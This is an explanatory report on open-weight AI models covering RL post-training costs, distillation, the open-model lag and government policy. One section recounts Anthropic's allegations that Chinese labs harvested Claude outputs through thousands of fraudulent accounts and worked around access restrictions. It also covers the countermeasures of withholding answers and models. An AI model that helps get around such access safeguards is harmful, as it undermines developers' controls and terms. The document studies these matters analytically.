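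A shortage of advanced chips may limit RL somewhat less than pretraining. Brand points out that Chinese-made chips are especially useful for running models, and a large part of RL is running the model to generate attempts. Z.ai adapted GLM-5 to run on seven Chinese chip platforms. A developer could in principle generate attempts on these chips and save its Nvidia processors for updating the weights.

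### What the reports leave out

DeepSeek's and Moonshot's long, technical reports are more useful for learning how to do RL than for working out what it cost. A full account of the cost would include the processor-hours for every specialist model and failed run, the bills for environments, and the pay of the people who built them. The published compute shares leave out those bills and wages, so they would not show whether a developer had spent less on environments and bought more processors instead.

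Olmo comes closest to a full account. The 150,000 processor-hours of its final RL run would cost around $300,000 at an assumed $2 an hour, though training a much larger model like K3 on long tasks must cost far more. Few developers are as open about their data. Lambert's *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* lists 26 notable reports on reasoning models from 2025. Developers released the weights for 24 of them, but all or most of the data for only ten of those. The developers of the other 14 open-weight models could keep their tasks for their own next models, which may be one reason open developers invest in environments despite giving away the models they train with them.

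### Would a closed developer have spent more?

The disclosures show that open developers have some reason to pay for RL. No company would build a system for millions of sandboxes, or train dozens of specialist models, just for appearances. But we can't tell from the disclosures whether the same companies would spend more if they kept their weights closed.

In the earlier example, a developer that kept 20 per cent of the value spent a sixteenth as much as one that kept 80 per cent. If post-training were ten times as valuable, the open developer would spend $400 million and the closed one $6.4 billion. A large budget is therefore weak evidence that openness hasn't reduced a developer's incentive to spend, unless we know what a similar closed developer would spend.

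Companies that make both open and closed models offer a better comparison, because they use the same engineers and equipment for both. In July 2025 Alibaba released an open-weight Qwen model with 235 billion parameters, trained to reason at length. Two months later it released Qwen3-Max, a closed model that Epoch estimates took about three times as much computing to train. The open model scored 145.8 on the ECI and the closed one 144.9. Alibaba had tuned the version Epoch tested to follow instructions rather than to reason at length, which probably explains why it did no better. Alibaba had therefore released an open model with reasoning training before it finished that training on its best closed model.

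OpenAI's releases are harder to interpret. Its open-weight gpt-oss-120b came out two days before GPT-5 and scored 140.8 to GPT-5's 150. Epoch estimates that gpt-oss took about as much computing to train as Alibaba's open model, which scored five points higher. OpenAI may have held back some of its post-training to protect GPT-5, or gpt-oss may have scored lower because it is half the size of Alibaba's model. Outsiders can't tell which unless OpenAI discloses how many hours of RL it gave gpt-oss and a closed model of similar size, such as one of its cheaper GPT-5 versions.

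## How much of the catching up comes from copying closed models

Open developers have stayed within about four or five months of the frontier with far less computing power than their closed rivals. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho notes that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined, and that OpenAI's advantage was larger still. Open developers keep up partly through the RL programmes at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. Anthropic and the US government say they also do so partly by training on the answers of American closed models.

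Ho looks at three ways to make up for a tenfold shortage of compute: inventing better methods, reproducing methods that richer companies invented, and training on the outputs of those companies' models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one. If a new algorithm halves everybody's costs, Anthropic can still do ten times as much as a developer with a tenth of its compute.

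### Inventing and reproducing methods

Having few processors can make researchers inventive, as when DeepSeek devised the RL method GRPO. A company with small training runs also loses less when a risky idea fails. But inventing takes compute, and AI companies use most of theirs for experiments. Some inventions, including the Transformer design behind nearly all language models, save more compute as training runs get larger, so the richest companies gain most from them.

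Richer companies can also pay more. Ho estimates that junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, a ratio of roughly two to one after adjusting for prices. He notes that OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, and thinks richer companies probably have an advantage in invention.

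Moonshot AI would dispute that. It says changes to K3's architecture made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2, and that a new training algorithm lets a model learn as much from 20 trillion tokens as it otherwise would from 40 trillion. Even if both figures are right, they only compare Moonshot's methods with its earlier ones. Closed developers have also become more efficient over the same period, by an amount they don't publish, and they can read Moonshot's technical reports.

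Reproducing other people's methods has sometimes worked well. A small academic team had little public information about AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, but came close to matching it within seven months. The team's version scored 80.3 per cent on a standard accuracy measure, against 90.2 for the original, and Ho estimates that it used about half the compute. DeepSeek's R1 followed OpenAI's o1 by four months. Epoch estimates that R1 took a tenth as much compute to train, though its figure for o1 is a guess.

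Rich companies can reproduce methods too. Ho has heard secondhand that Anthropic had its own version of o1's method working about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

Training also takes time. Even if Moonshot found out exactly how a new closed model worked on the day it came out, it would still have to train its own model, which Ho assumes would take about three months. The closed developer would keep improving in the meantime. On that assumption, training time alone would account for most of a four-month lag. But three months is more realistic for a whole new model than for a change to post-training. Z.ai needed only about one extra month of RL to turn GLM-5.2 into the much stronger GLM-5.3.

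Z.ai and MiniMax spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. If reproducing methods saved most of the cost of research, the reverse would be true. Ho doubts that reproduction comes close to offsetting a tenfold difference.

### Three ways to learn from a teacher

How distillation works depends on what the teacher model supplies. Suppose the teacher is halfway through a maths problem and assigns probabilities of 0.6 to "factorise", 0.3 to "substitute" and 0.1 to "differentiate" as the next word. The student assigns the same words 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

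In the simplest method, the teacher writes an answer and the student learns to predict it, as in ordinary supervised fine-tuning. If the answer says "factorise", training raises the student's probability for that word and lowers the others. This one answer doesn't show that "substitute" was a reasonable second choice. The student could learn that only from many answers to similar problems, about three in ten of which used "substitute".

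The student learns more from each word if it can see all of the teacher's probabilities. Training then reduces the difference between the two sets, which researchers usually measure with a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the teacher's probabilities are p and the student's are q, it is the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all the possible words:

0.6 ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.088

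The result is zero when the two models agree exactly. The simpler method, training on written answers, would aim for the same agreement if the supply of answers were unlimited, but it needs far more text to reach it. "Distillation" originally meant matching probabilities, and people now use the word for both methods.

A student model trained only on the teacher's answers may not be able to recover from its own mistakes. If it goes wrong on 1 per cent of steps and never recovers, it will finish only about 13 per cent of 200-step tasks. The remedy is to have the student attempt the task and the teacher correct it. DeepSeek does this using its own specialist models as teachers, which supply a probability for every token the student writes. In a cruder version, the teacher reads the attempt and replies with a grade or a written correction.

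A paid interface returns text, so customers can collect written answers and ask for grades and corrections. They normally can't get the full probabilities for the teacher's words or the student's. Even a partial list would be hard to use, because different developers' models split text into different tokens. Closed developers can also withhold some of the text. Anthropic now shows customers a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full version. It also forbids this kind of copying in its terms of service and does not sell Claude in China.

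Anyone who can run an open-weight teacher model can read all of its probabilities and its full reasoning. But if the student model splits text differently, its tokens still won't match the teacher's.

### How much of the teacher's ability survives

In the best-known experiment, in January 2025, DeepSeek used R1 to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models. The training set contained 800,000 examples of around 5,000 tokens each, or about 4 billion tokens in total. The table gives percentage scores on AIME (competition maths), MATH (a broader and easier set of maths problems) and the science test GPQA Diamond.

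| Model | Parameters (billion) | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 active | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B | 32 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B | 14 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B | 7 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

On AIME, the largest student reached about nine-tenths of R1's score, and the smallest reached just over a third. On MATH, even the smallest reached 86 per cent of R1's score. On GPQA, the smallest scored only about 9 points above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, as each question has four possible answers.

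The apparent saving in compute therefore depends heavily on the test. Ho calculates that the distilled Qwen models needed several times less pretraining compute than usual to reach their GPQA scores, and at least hundreds of times less for MATH. Both figures are for narrow skills, and he has only indirect evidence for a wide range of skills. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods Ai2 used. People comparing answers from GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 mini preferred GPT-5 only 56 per cent of the time, though OpenAI's mini models often do worse on questions that require knowing a lot of facts.

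Ho guesses from this that distillation can save several times the compute, but probably not ten times. If a developer with a tenth of Anthropic's compute used distillation to make that compute go three times as far, it would still have less than a third of Anthropic's effective compute. The developer would also still have to pay for pretraining. DeepSeek's student models were Qwen models that Alibaba had already pretrained.

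These experiments are from 2025 and mostly involve single questions, whereas open developers now want their models to do long tasks with tools. In July 2026 Lambert and Brand discussed more recent attempts to improve the best public set of reasoning examples, whose answers came from QwQ-32B, an old Alibaba model. Lambert said many people had tried replacing them with answers from a much stronger model, such as GLM-5.2, without producing a better student, and nobody knows why. He wasn't sure that training Olmo on Claude's complete reasoning would make Olmo any smarter. This is one researcher's account of other people's failures, but it is a reason for caution about assuming that the strongest model is the best teacher.

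### What Anthropic says it found

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said it had identified the companies from internet addresses and details attached to the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

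None of the three companies had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The same month, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions to harvest its models' outputs, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy.

Lambert has suggested that an exchange might average 10,000 tokens. Ho uses that figure to estimate that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to only 1.5 billion, so the February accusation is much more serious for MiniMax than for DeepSeek. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, MiniMax's 100 billion would have cost $1.5 million, compared with the $297 million it spent on research and development in the first half of 2026.

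Anthropic made larger claims in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies and gives totals for five of them.

| Company | Exchanges (million) | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 | May to July |
| Moonshot | 23 | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 | 14 days in July |
| Z.ai | 3.4 | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | 0.4 | 20 days in March and April |

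Anthropic also alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, sent back Claude's answers and kept exchanges for training. China's Commerce Ministry said American officials' accusations of large-scale distillation had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026).

Outsiders can't check the totals, and Anthropic competes with all of these companies. It also supports export controls on chips, and argued in February that Chinese progress was not evidence against the controls because it depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. But the accusations are detailed, and other American developers have reported similar activity, so copying probably took place on a large scale.

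How much the copying helped is much less clear. Alibaba collected about eight times as many exchanges per day as Z.ai, yet in July Lambert and Brand put Z.ai and Moonshot in the top rank of open developers and Alibaba a step below. Anthropic counted only the traffic it detected on its own service, so the true ratio may differ. Still, if copying were the main source of an open model's strength, Alibaba should have been well ahead.

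Some of GLM-5.3's large improvement in cyber security may have come from training on a closed model's solutions, although its unchanged base model had suggested that Z.ai simply did more RL. Anthropic says that before the release, Z.ai's researchers turned public records of software flaws into practice challenges, collected solutions from another American company's best model, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. Z.ai still had to build the challenges, and could then use them for its own RL.

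Anthropic says Z.ai first tried to use Claude Fable for this work and gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards made the results worse. Anthropic has seen no attempts to copy its Mythos models, which are not on general sale. A closed developer can therefore make copying harder, but only by withholding some answers or some models from customers.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 22 July 2026, six days after Kimi K3 went on sale, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop the model. The Chinese embassy in Washington called his comments "entirely unfounded", according to The Standard's *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said officials were finding "watermarks" of American models in Chinese ones, but the Treasury did not explain what he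 meant, Dir.bg's *Разследване* reports. Researchers complained about the lack of evidence, according to Shen (2026) in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

Moonshot had already answered such rumours on 21 July, when Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, said K3's improvement came from original work on its architecture and that K3 was not a distilled copy of existing models. His statement could be true even if Moonshot had used Claude's answers in fine-tuning.

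The dates count against the claim about Fable. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the data company Snorkel AI, pointed out that Fable had been publicly available only since 1 July, which he thought left too little time to generate the data, train a model and release it. Fable had also been on sale briefly from 9 June, before the US government withdrew it over security concerns. Counting from that date, Moonshot had 37 days, and Fable was unavailable for some of them. That might be enough for a late round of fine-tuning, but K3 must have finished pretraining, and probably most of its RL, before Moonshot could have used Fable much.

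Moonshot had much longer to learn from older Claude models. In the ten-day sample that Anthropic describes, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests, the vast majority to Opus. Anthropic's published evidence therefore supports the view that Moonshot copied from Claude in the months around K3's launch, but not Kratsios's more specific claim.

K3's answers provide similar evidence. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, found that K3, Moonshot AI's model, called itself Claude in a significant share of them. As Lambert and Brand explain, a model usually picks up its manner and identity during supervised fine-tuning, so K3's training data probably included Claude's text. This doesn't show how much of K3's ability came from that text. Some of it could have come from public web pages, where people post a lot of Claude's answers.

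Researchers have compared the words and phrases that different models overuse. The results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Gemini's, but Ho isn't sure how much weight to give this evidence. He has also heard suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs. Elon Musk has said that his company distilled OpenAI's models while developing Grok, so closed developers may also gain something from copying.

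Two people with no obvious reason to praise Moonshot doubt that copying explains K3's performance. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, criticized K3's release as bad for investment in frontier models but conceded that distillation could not account for how well K3 performs. Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company Arena ranks models by users' votes, told The Information that K3 challenges the idea that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones.

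### Why RL limits what copying can do

Lambert wrote in February, six days before Anthropic's first accusation, that distillation probably explained much of how open developers kept catching up, but that it was becoming less important as RL grew. He argues that a teacher model's answers are most useful in supervised fine-tuning, where they give the student model a starting point for using tools or approaching a new kind of task. A few years ago a developer could get close to the frontier with enough good examples, but now most of the gains come from RL.

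After K3's release, the Stratechery writer Thompson argued instead that RL made distillation more valuable, because a closed model could grade the student model's attempts. Lambert replied that a large RL run involves tens of millions of attempts, so grading them with a model like Fable would be ruinously expensive and very slow, and might work no better than using a smaller, purpose-built grader.

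His point about delay may be stronger than his point about cost. If grading one attempt meant reading 50,000 tokens at $5 per million (both invented figures), grading 30 million attempts would cost $7.5 million, which Z.ai or Moonshot could probably afford for an important model. The delay is harder to avoid, because thousands of processors might sit idle waiting for grades from a distant, overloaded service.

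Anthropic's totals also make it unlikely that Claude graded K3's attempts on that scale. Moonshot ran K3 in about 51 million sandboxes during training and evaluation, while Anthropic counted 23 million exchanges from Moonshot for all purposes between May and July. Unless Anthropic missed most of the traffic, Claude can't have graded most of the attempts.

But a closed model can help with RL in ways that need far fewer requests. According to Anthropic, some companies used Claude to generate the "tens of thousands of unique tasks" that RL requires. In September, Anthropic added that Z.ai had Claude write tasks, solutions and tests, and that Alibaba used Claude to help develop RL environments. Since the student can attempt each task many times, one request to the teacher may support hundreds of attempts. This help may be worth more than the teacher's answers, because environments are expensive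 and hard to buy. Lambert himself says the difficult part is now finding problems that are hard for current models and that they can't solve by cheating.

Lambert thinks a developer can gain a few months in a particular field by collecting samples from a closed model that is unusually good at it. He and Brand add that if copying were enough, everyone could catch up with GLM or K3 by distilling those models, which is legal and technically easier than distilling closed ones. Few companies have managed it, although K3's weights had not been released when they made this argument and only GLM-5.2's were available.

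### Less RL, or more

Copying could reduce how much an open developer should spend on its own RL by replacing some of it, or increase that amount by making the RL more productive. In the earlier example, a developer that kept 20 per cent of the value spent 4 million dollars and created 40 million dollars of value.

Suppose a closed model's answers can replace 3 million dollars of RL at almost no cost. A developer that still wants 4 million dollars' worth of post-training then spends only 1 million. Suppose instead that the answers give the developer a better starting point, so that every level of RL spending creates twice as much value. An extra dollar now earns more, so the most profitable amount to spend rises from 4 million to 16 million dollars.

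| Effect of copying | Developer's own spending ($ million) | Value created ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| No copying | 4 | 40 |
| Replaces 3 million of RL | 1 | 40 |
| Doubles the value of RL | 16 | 160 |

If copying replaces RL, blocking copying should make open developers spend more of their own money to get models about as good as before. If copying makes RL more productive, a block should reduce both their spending and the quality of their models.

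The companies with the largest known open RL programmes are among those Anthropic accuses of copying the most. That fits the idea that copying gives RL a better starting point, as does their use of Claude to write tasks. But it doesn't rule out that copying replaces some RL, because companies with plenty of money and staff may do more of everything. DeepSeek and Moonshot might have spent twice as much on RL without access to Claude.

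Kimi K3.1 Pro is a small test of the replacement case. It went on sale 52 days after Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 with new protections against copying. Moonshot had put far more compute into post-training K3.1 Pro than K3, and the new model's release-day lag was the shortest Raschka lists. If the protections worked, this is the result we would expect if the replacement case were right. However, Moonshot may have collected what it needed before the protections were introduced, found a way around them or obtained more processors.

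Copying may also weaken closed developers' reasons to invest, since rivals capture some of the value those developers create. If it cut a closed developer's share of that value from 80 to 70 per cent, the most profitable level of spending in the example would fall from 64 million dollars to 49 million. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, says in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) that if the accusations are true, open models are largely free-riding on closed developers' spending. On that view, open developers could have weak reasons to pay for post-training and still keep a short lag, as long as closed developers kept paying for it and selling access to their models.

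To measure how much copying contributes, a developer would need to train two models from the same base with the same RL, giving one examples from the latest Claude and the other examples from an older open model. Brand calls the size of the difference an open question. He doubts that any company will publish the answer, because the company would have to reveal how it got Claude's reasoning. The policy researcher Miles Brundage has also said that no good estimate of the effect exists. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can deliver "significant uplift" with fewer exchanges than these companies collected, but it has not published the figures, which could supply part of an estimate.

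## Whether strong models will keep being released

A model counts towards the open-weight lag only if its developer publishes the weights. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights private, Raschka's figure for the lag on 3 December 2026 could have been as high as Ergo's 177 days instead of 93, even though Moonshot would have done the same post-training.

### Decisions in both directions

Meta published the weights of its Llama models for several years and gave commercial reasons for doing so. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) summarises them: businesses want to customise their models, keep sensitive data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier. Meta also acknowledged that it would benefit if Llama were widely used. In April 2026, however, it launched Muse Spark and kept the weights private. It has not given up open releases altogether, since it released a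 separate open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, later that year.

A month before Muse Spark came out, Lambert questioned the usual argument for Meta's openness, which is that companies sometimes give away one product to increase demand for another they sell. In *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, an Interconnects conversation with the policy writer Dean Ball, Lambert pointed out that nobody had ever done this with something that cost a trillion dollars to make.

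Alibaba, by contrast, moved toward open release. Lambert notes that the company had usually sold its largest models only through its cloud business. On 19 July 2026, three days after Kimi K3 went on sale, it previewed Qwen 3.8 and promised to publish the weights. Mowshowitz guesses that Alibaba's closed models could not compete with other closed models, though he says he has no inside information. K3 may also have forced the decision, since few customers would pay for a closed Qwen if they could download a stronger model.

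According to Tunguz, Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July and hopes it will bring customers to its Tinker service. The company used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of Inkling's post-training data, according to the newsletter post *The Once and Future Kimi*. An American open release therefore depended partly on a Chinese one. If Moonshot stopped releasing its models, some other developers would also find it harder to produce open models.

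Amazon and Nvidia both have something else to sell, cloud computing and chips respectively. Nvidia's plans became less certain when its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November 2026. Revell (2026) reported the resignation for Fox Business in *Colette Kress named Nvidia interim CEO*, and Nvidia confirmed it. The chair of Nvidia's board said he expected the product roadmap to continue without interruption, but did not mention open models. Nvidia still has the same commercial reason to make Nemotron, but a new chief executive looking for savings could easily cut a programme whose returns are so indirect.

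### Do developers stop publishing when they get ahead?

A common explanation is that developers publish weights when they are behind, because few people would pay for their models anyway, and stop when they get ahead. Ball, who now works for OpenAI, gave both this and ideology as reasons for Chinese companies' openness in a July 2026 post about Kimi K3.

The table shows Lambert's rough ranking of the leading developers that month, by their best publicly available model.

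| Rank | Developer and model | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | No |
| 2 | OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | No |
| 3 | Moonshot, Kimi K3 | Yes, from 27 July |
| 4 | SpaceXAI, Grok 4.5 | No |
| 5 | Z.ai, GLM-5.2 | Yes |
| 6 | Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | No |
| 7 | Google, Gemini Flash 3.5 | No |
| 8 | Alibaba, Qwen 3.7 Max | No, but promised for Qwen 3.8 |

The top two developers kept their best models closed, which fits the explanation. But four of the six developers ranked below them did the same, so being behind is not enough to make a company release its best model openly.

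According to News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot turned to open releases after DeepSeek's R1 pushed its Kimi app from third to seventh place in monthly users in China. Lambert thinks Chinese developers in general began publishing their models because they needed adoption, attention and feedback, especially from the San Francisco Bay Area.

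Moonshot had to turn away new subscribers within three days of launching K3 because it had more customers than it could serve, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. A company in that position loses little when other firms host its model, since it couldn't have served those customers itself. It would have more to lose if it obtained more chips.

*The Once and Future Kimi* proposes a different test. To publish a frontier model, a company must have enough computing power to train one and no income from paid access to lose to the free version. Thinking Machines and Nvidia fit the second condition reasonably well. Z.ai does not, since it gets most of its revenue from its platform and paid interface, yet it still publishes its weights. Meta is a counterexample in the other direction, because it closed Muse Spark even though it makes its money from advertising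 and had little income from paid access to protect.

No current open developer has led the closed developers overall, so we have no proper test of whether one would stop releasing its models after taking the lead. The nearest case is the largest version of GPT-2, one of the strongest language models of its time, which OpenAI published 264 days after announcing it. But OpenAI delayed that release over fears of misuse, and it had no large business selling access to models. A company that took the lead today would give up far more income by releasing its model.

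### Whether open models reduce investment at the frontier

Open releases may also affect the lag by reducing how much closed developers can spend. In his post on K3, which Mowshowitz reproduces in full, Ball calls open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they deter spending on AI infrastructure. If customers can get a nearly equivalent model cheaply, OpenAI and Anthropic have to charge less, and investors have less reason to pay for the next generation of data centres.

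Ball thinks this could end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as a public service. He says that when he worked in government, many people lobbied him for a federally funded data centre costing tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, where start-ups could train models at subsidised prices and then give them away.

He now has an obvious interest in the argument, but he had already made part of it in March, when he told Lambert that a world in which AI models became interchangeable commodities would be "really bleak". But in the same conversation he also called open weights an "insurance policy" against governments gaining too much control over AI.

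Lambert agrees with Ball that lower margins leave closed developers with less profit to reinvest, and that investors who expect lower profits will invest less. Unlike Ball, he welcomes this, because cheap models spread the benefits of AI more widely and slower progress at the frontier gives people more time to deal with new capabilities. He doesn't expect the effect to stop OpenAI and Anthropic from becoming two of the world's most valuable companies.

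A simple calculation from 2024 helps to separate the two effects. In *How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, the LessWrong user jessicata considers a single closed developer selling to n identical customers for m days. A model that cost x to train is worth f(x) a day to each customer. If the best open model cost x and the closed one cost y, customers will pay only for the difference, so the closed developer's revenue is

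nm(f(y) − f(x))

A better open model reduces this revenue. But if the developer replaces its model with a better one that costs z, the upgrade adds nm(f(z) − f(y)), which does not depend on the open model. The open model affects the decision to upgrade only if it will overtake the developer's present model.

The table gives an example with invented numbers. A million customers buy access for 300 days, and the closed model is worth $2 a day to each of them, or $3 after an upgrade.

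| Value of the open model per day | Revenue without the upgrade ($ million) | Revenue with it ($ million) | Gain from upgrading ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 throughout | 300 | 600 | 300 |
| $1.50 throughout | 150 | 450 | 300 |
| $1 for 100 days, then $2.50 | 100 | 300 | 200 |

In the second row, the developer still gains $300 million by upgrading, but its present model brings in only half as much money to pay for the work. It may need investors, which makes Lambert's point about fundraising relevant. In the third row, the open model overtakes the closed developer's old one after 100 days. A $250 million upgrade would then lose money, though it would be profitable in the other two cases.

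With a lag of four or five months, the third row is the most realistic. A closed developer that stopped improving its model would soon fall behind a free one, so part of what it spends on the next model only preserves its existing advantage. This supports Ball's view, but the calculation leaves out a good deal, including competition among closed developers and jessicata's point that open models may also make closed ones easier to train. Mowshowitz thinks this sharing of methods was historically important, but he suspects that if all frontier models had to be open, the lost income would outweigh the benefit.

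An investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 per cent of companies' queries and that the remaining 5 per cent might go to OpenAI or Anthropic. For routine work, a better model is worth hardly any more than a free one, so closed developers can charge almost nothing extra. The effect on investment therefore depends on how much customers will pay for the hardest 5 per cent of queries.

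A blogger's reply to Ball, *Open-source communism*, argues that closed developers will keep their customers through better tools and integrations even if open models become as good as theirs. It compares weights to programming languages, which Google and Microsoft give away while still raising capital easily. The point about tools is plausible, since people tend to stay with the coding agent they know. The comparison with languages is weaker, because a programming language costs far less to develop than a frontier model and Google never depended on selling languages.

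Nvidia's shares fell after K3's launch over fears that China was catching up, according to Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026). But the article also describes K3 as good news for Nvidia, because running the full model takes several million dollars' worth of Nvidia's processors. In *Moonshot's Red Queen*, the investor Gavin Baker also suggests that more of the gains from AI may now go to hardware companies than to the big developers. If he is right, money could keep flowing into data centres while less of it pays for training new closed models.

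If frontier progress slowed, the measured lag would also shorten, at least for a while, even if no open developer spent more on post-training. Open developers that rely on closed models for methods and training data would probably slow down later too.

### What governments can change

The US government can make Chinese open-weight models harder to use in America, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. Lambert quotes an Axios report on measures that officials considered in 2025:

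- adding several Chinese developers to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which would effectively have cut off American access without a licence;
- issuing a security advisory to discourage companies from using Chinese models;
- allowing American companies to host the models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches;
- using the government's powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models.

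In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable, which added another possible justification for restricting open weights. IDC's *In Defense of Open Models* (2026) describes a renewed dispute over whether unauthorised distillation justifies government restrictions, and argues that it does not, because companies need open models and open post-training tools to build their own AI.

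Ball predicted that the administration would avoid an outright ban and create doubt instead. An official warning that Chinese models might contain backdoors could scare off banks and other regulated companies, even if the evidence was thin. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called this use of regulatory uncertainty "completely unacceptable". He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors, according to News Anyway. Ball later said that he had been making a prediction, not a recommendation.

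Restrictions like these would give Moonshot less reason to publish. It would lose licence fees from American hosting companies and get less attention from the Bay Area developers whom Chinese companies originally wanted to reach. It might then publish less or spend less on post-training. Lambert also warns that American defenders would lose access to models that attackers abroad could still use.

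Government pressure on closed developers can increase demand for open models. In March 2026 the US Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Ball told Lambert that the dispute would add to this demand, and that foreign governments already feared an American president might switch off public services that ran on American closed models. They discussed whether sovereign wealth funds, pension funds or a group of large companies might pay for open models. Public money would reduce the need to earn back the cost of post-training, but so far it has paid for much smaller efforts. Lambert expected the models backed by the United Arab Emirates to be "pretty good" without affecting the frontier.

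China's government currently favours openness. Commey notes that the government's 2025 plan for global AI governance called for cross-border open-source communities, and that President Xi endorsed openness in person in July 2026. Chinese rules place duties on companies that offer AI services to the public but give the government no control over model copies held abroad.

Observers disagree about how long this support will last. Lambert infers that Chinese officials are watching the risks and do not yet find them serious. Ball is surprised that they allow such strong releases and attributes this mostly to "strategic blindness". Mowshowitz expects them to take advantage of openness for as long as they can, then impose strict limits if they have to. He put the chance that people would regret K3's release at about 10 per cent. If a later model caused obvious harm, China could end the supply of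 strong open weights much faster than any change in developers' finances would.

Limits on chips work more slowly. In January 2026 the US government began reviewing applications to export Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to approved Chinese buyers case by case, instead of refusing them by default. Guidance in May kept the licence requirement for companies based in China and certain other countries, wherever the chips were going. Commey points out that such rules may slow the training of future models but cannot stop a Chinese company from releasing one it has already trained.

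Export controls may even encourage publication. Ball regards China's open-weight strategy as partly an unintended result of the controls, because Chinese companies lack the processors to serve customers. With more chips, Moonshot could do more RL and train stronger models, which should shorten the lag. But it could also sell more access itself, which would give it a stronger reason to keep the weights private. It is hard to say which effect would be larger.

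### How long withholding delays different people

Governments and developers often defend withholding a model by arguing that it gains time. Commey formally models who is delayed and whether society benefits. In this analysis, a developer has a finished AI model that could be used for attack or defence and chooses among four policies: controlled access, a period of access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions.

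If a developer doesn't release a strong model, sophisticated attackers such as state agencies can look for a substitute by stealing weights, training a model on a closed model's outputs, buying access through intermediaries or using a model released abroad. Defenders can look for substitutes too, but many have fewer resources. Opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is cheap and easy to get.

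If a developer withholds its model, each of the first two groups finds an adequate substitute at a random time. The rate λ sets how quickly this happens, with an average wait of 1/λ years. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. With a discount rate ρ, a group's expected access over time, counting earlier access more heavily, is

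A = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)]

Commey sets ρ at 0.35, so the attackers' score is 2.09 and the defenders' is 1.90. Immediate release would give both groups a score of 2.86. The paper's main result is that withholding a model leaves attackers with better access than defenders whenever attackers find substitutes faster.

A release would most help the groups that acquire substitutes at the lowest of these rates, λ. After t years without a release, a group still lacks a substitute with probability e^(−λt), and a release would reduce that probability to zero. The table gives the figures after one year.

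| Group | Chance of having a substitute without release | Increase from release |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 61% | 39 points |
| Defenders | 50% | 50 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | Close to 0% | Almost 100 points |

Defenders gain more than sophisticated attackers, but opportunistic attackers gain most of all. The result therefore does not show that release is better. Whether release is better also depends on how much harm each group of attackers does, how much protection defenders provide, the wider benefits of open access, and the drawback of being unable to withdraw the weights.

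In a simplified version, Commey finds the rate above which release becomes the better policy. Let θ be the advantage of withholding if sophisticated attackers never found a substitute, as a share of all the harm they could do with the AI model. If θ lies between 0 and 1, the threshold is

λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

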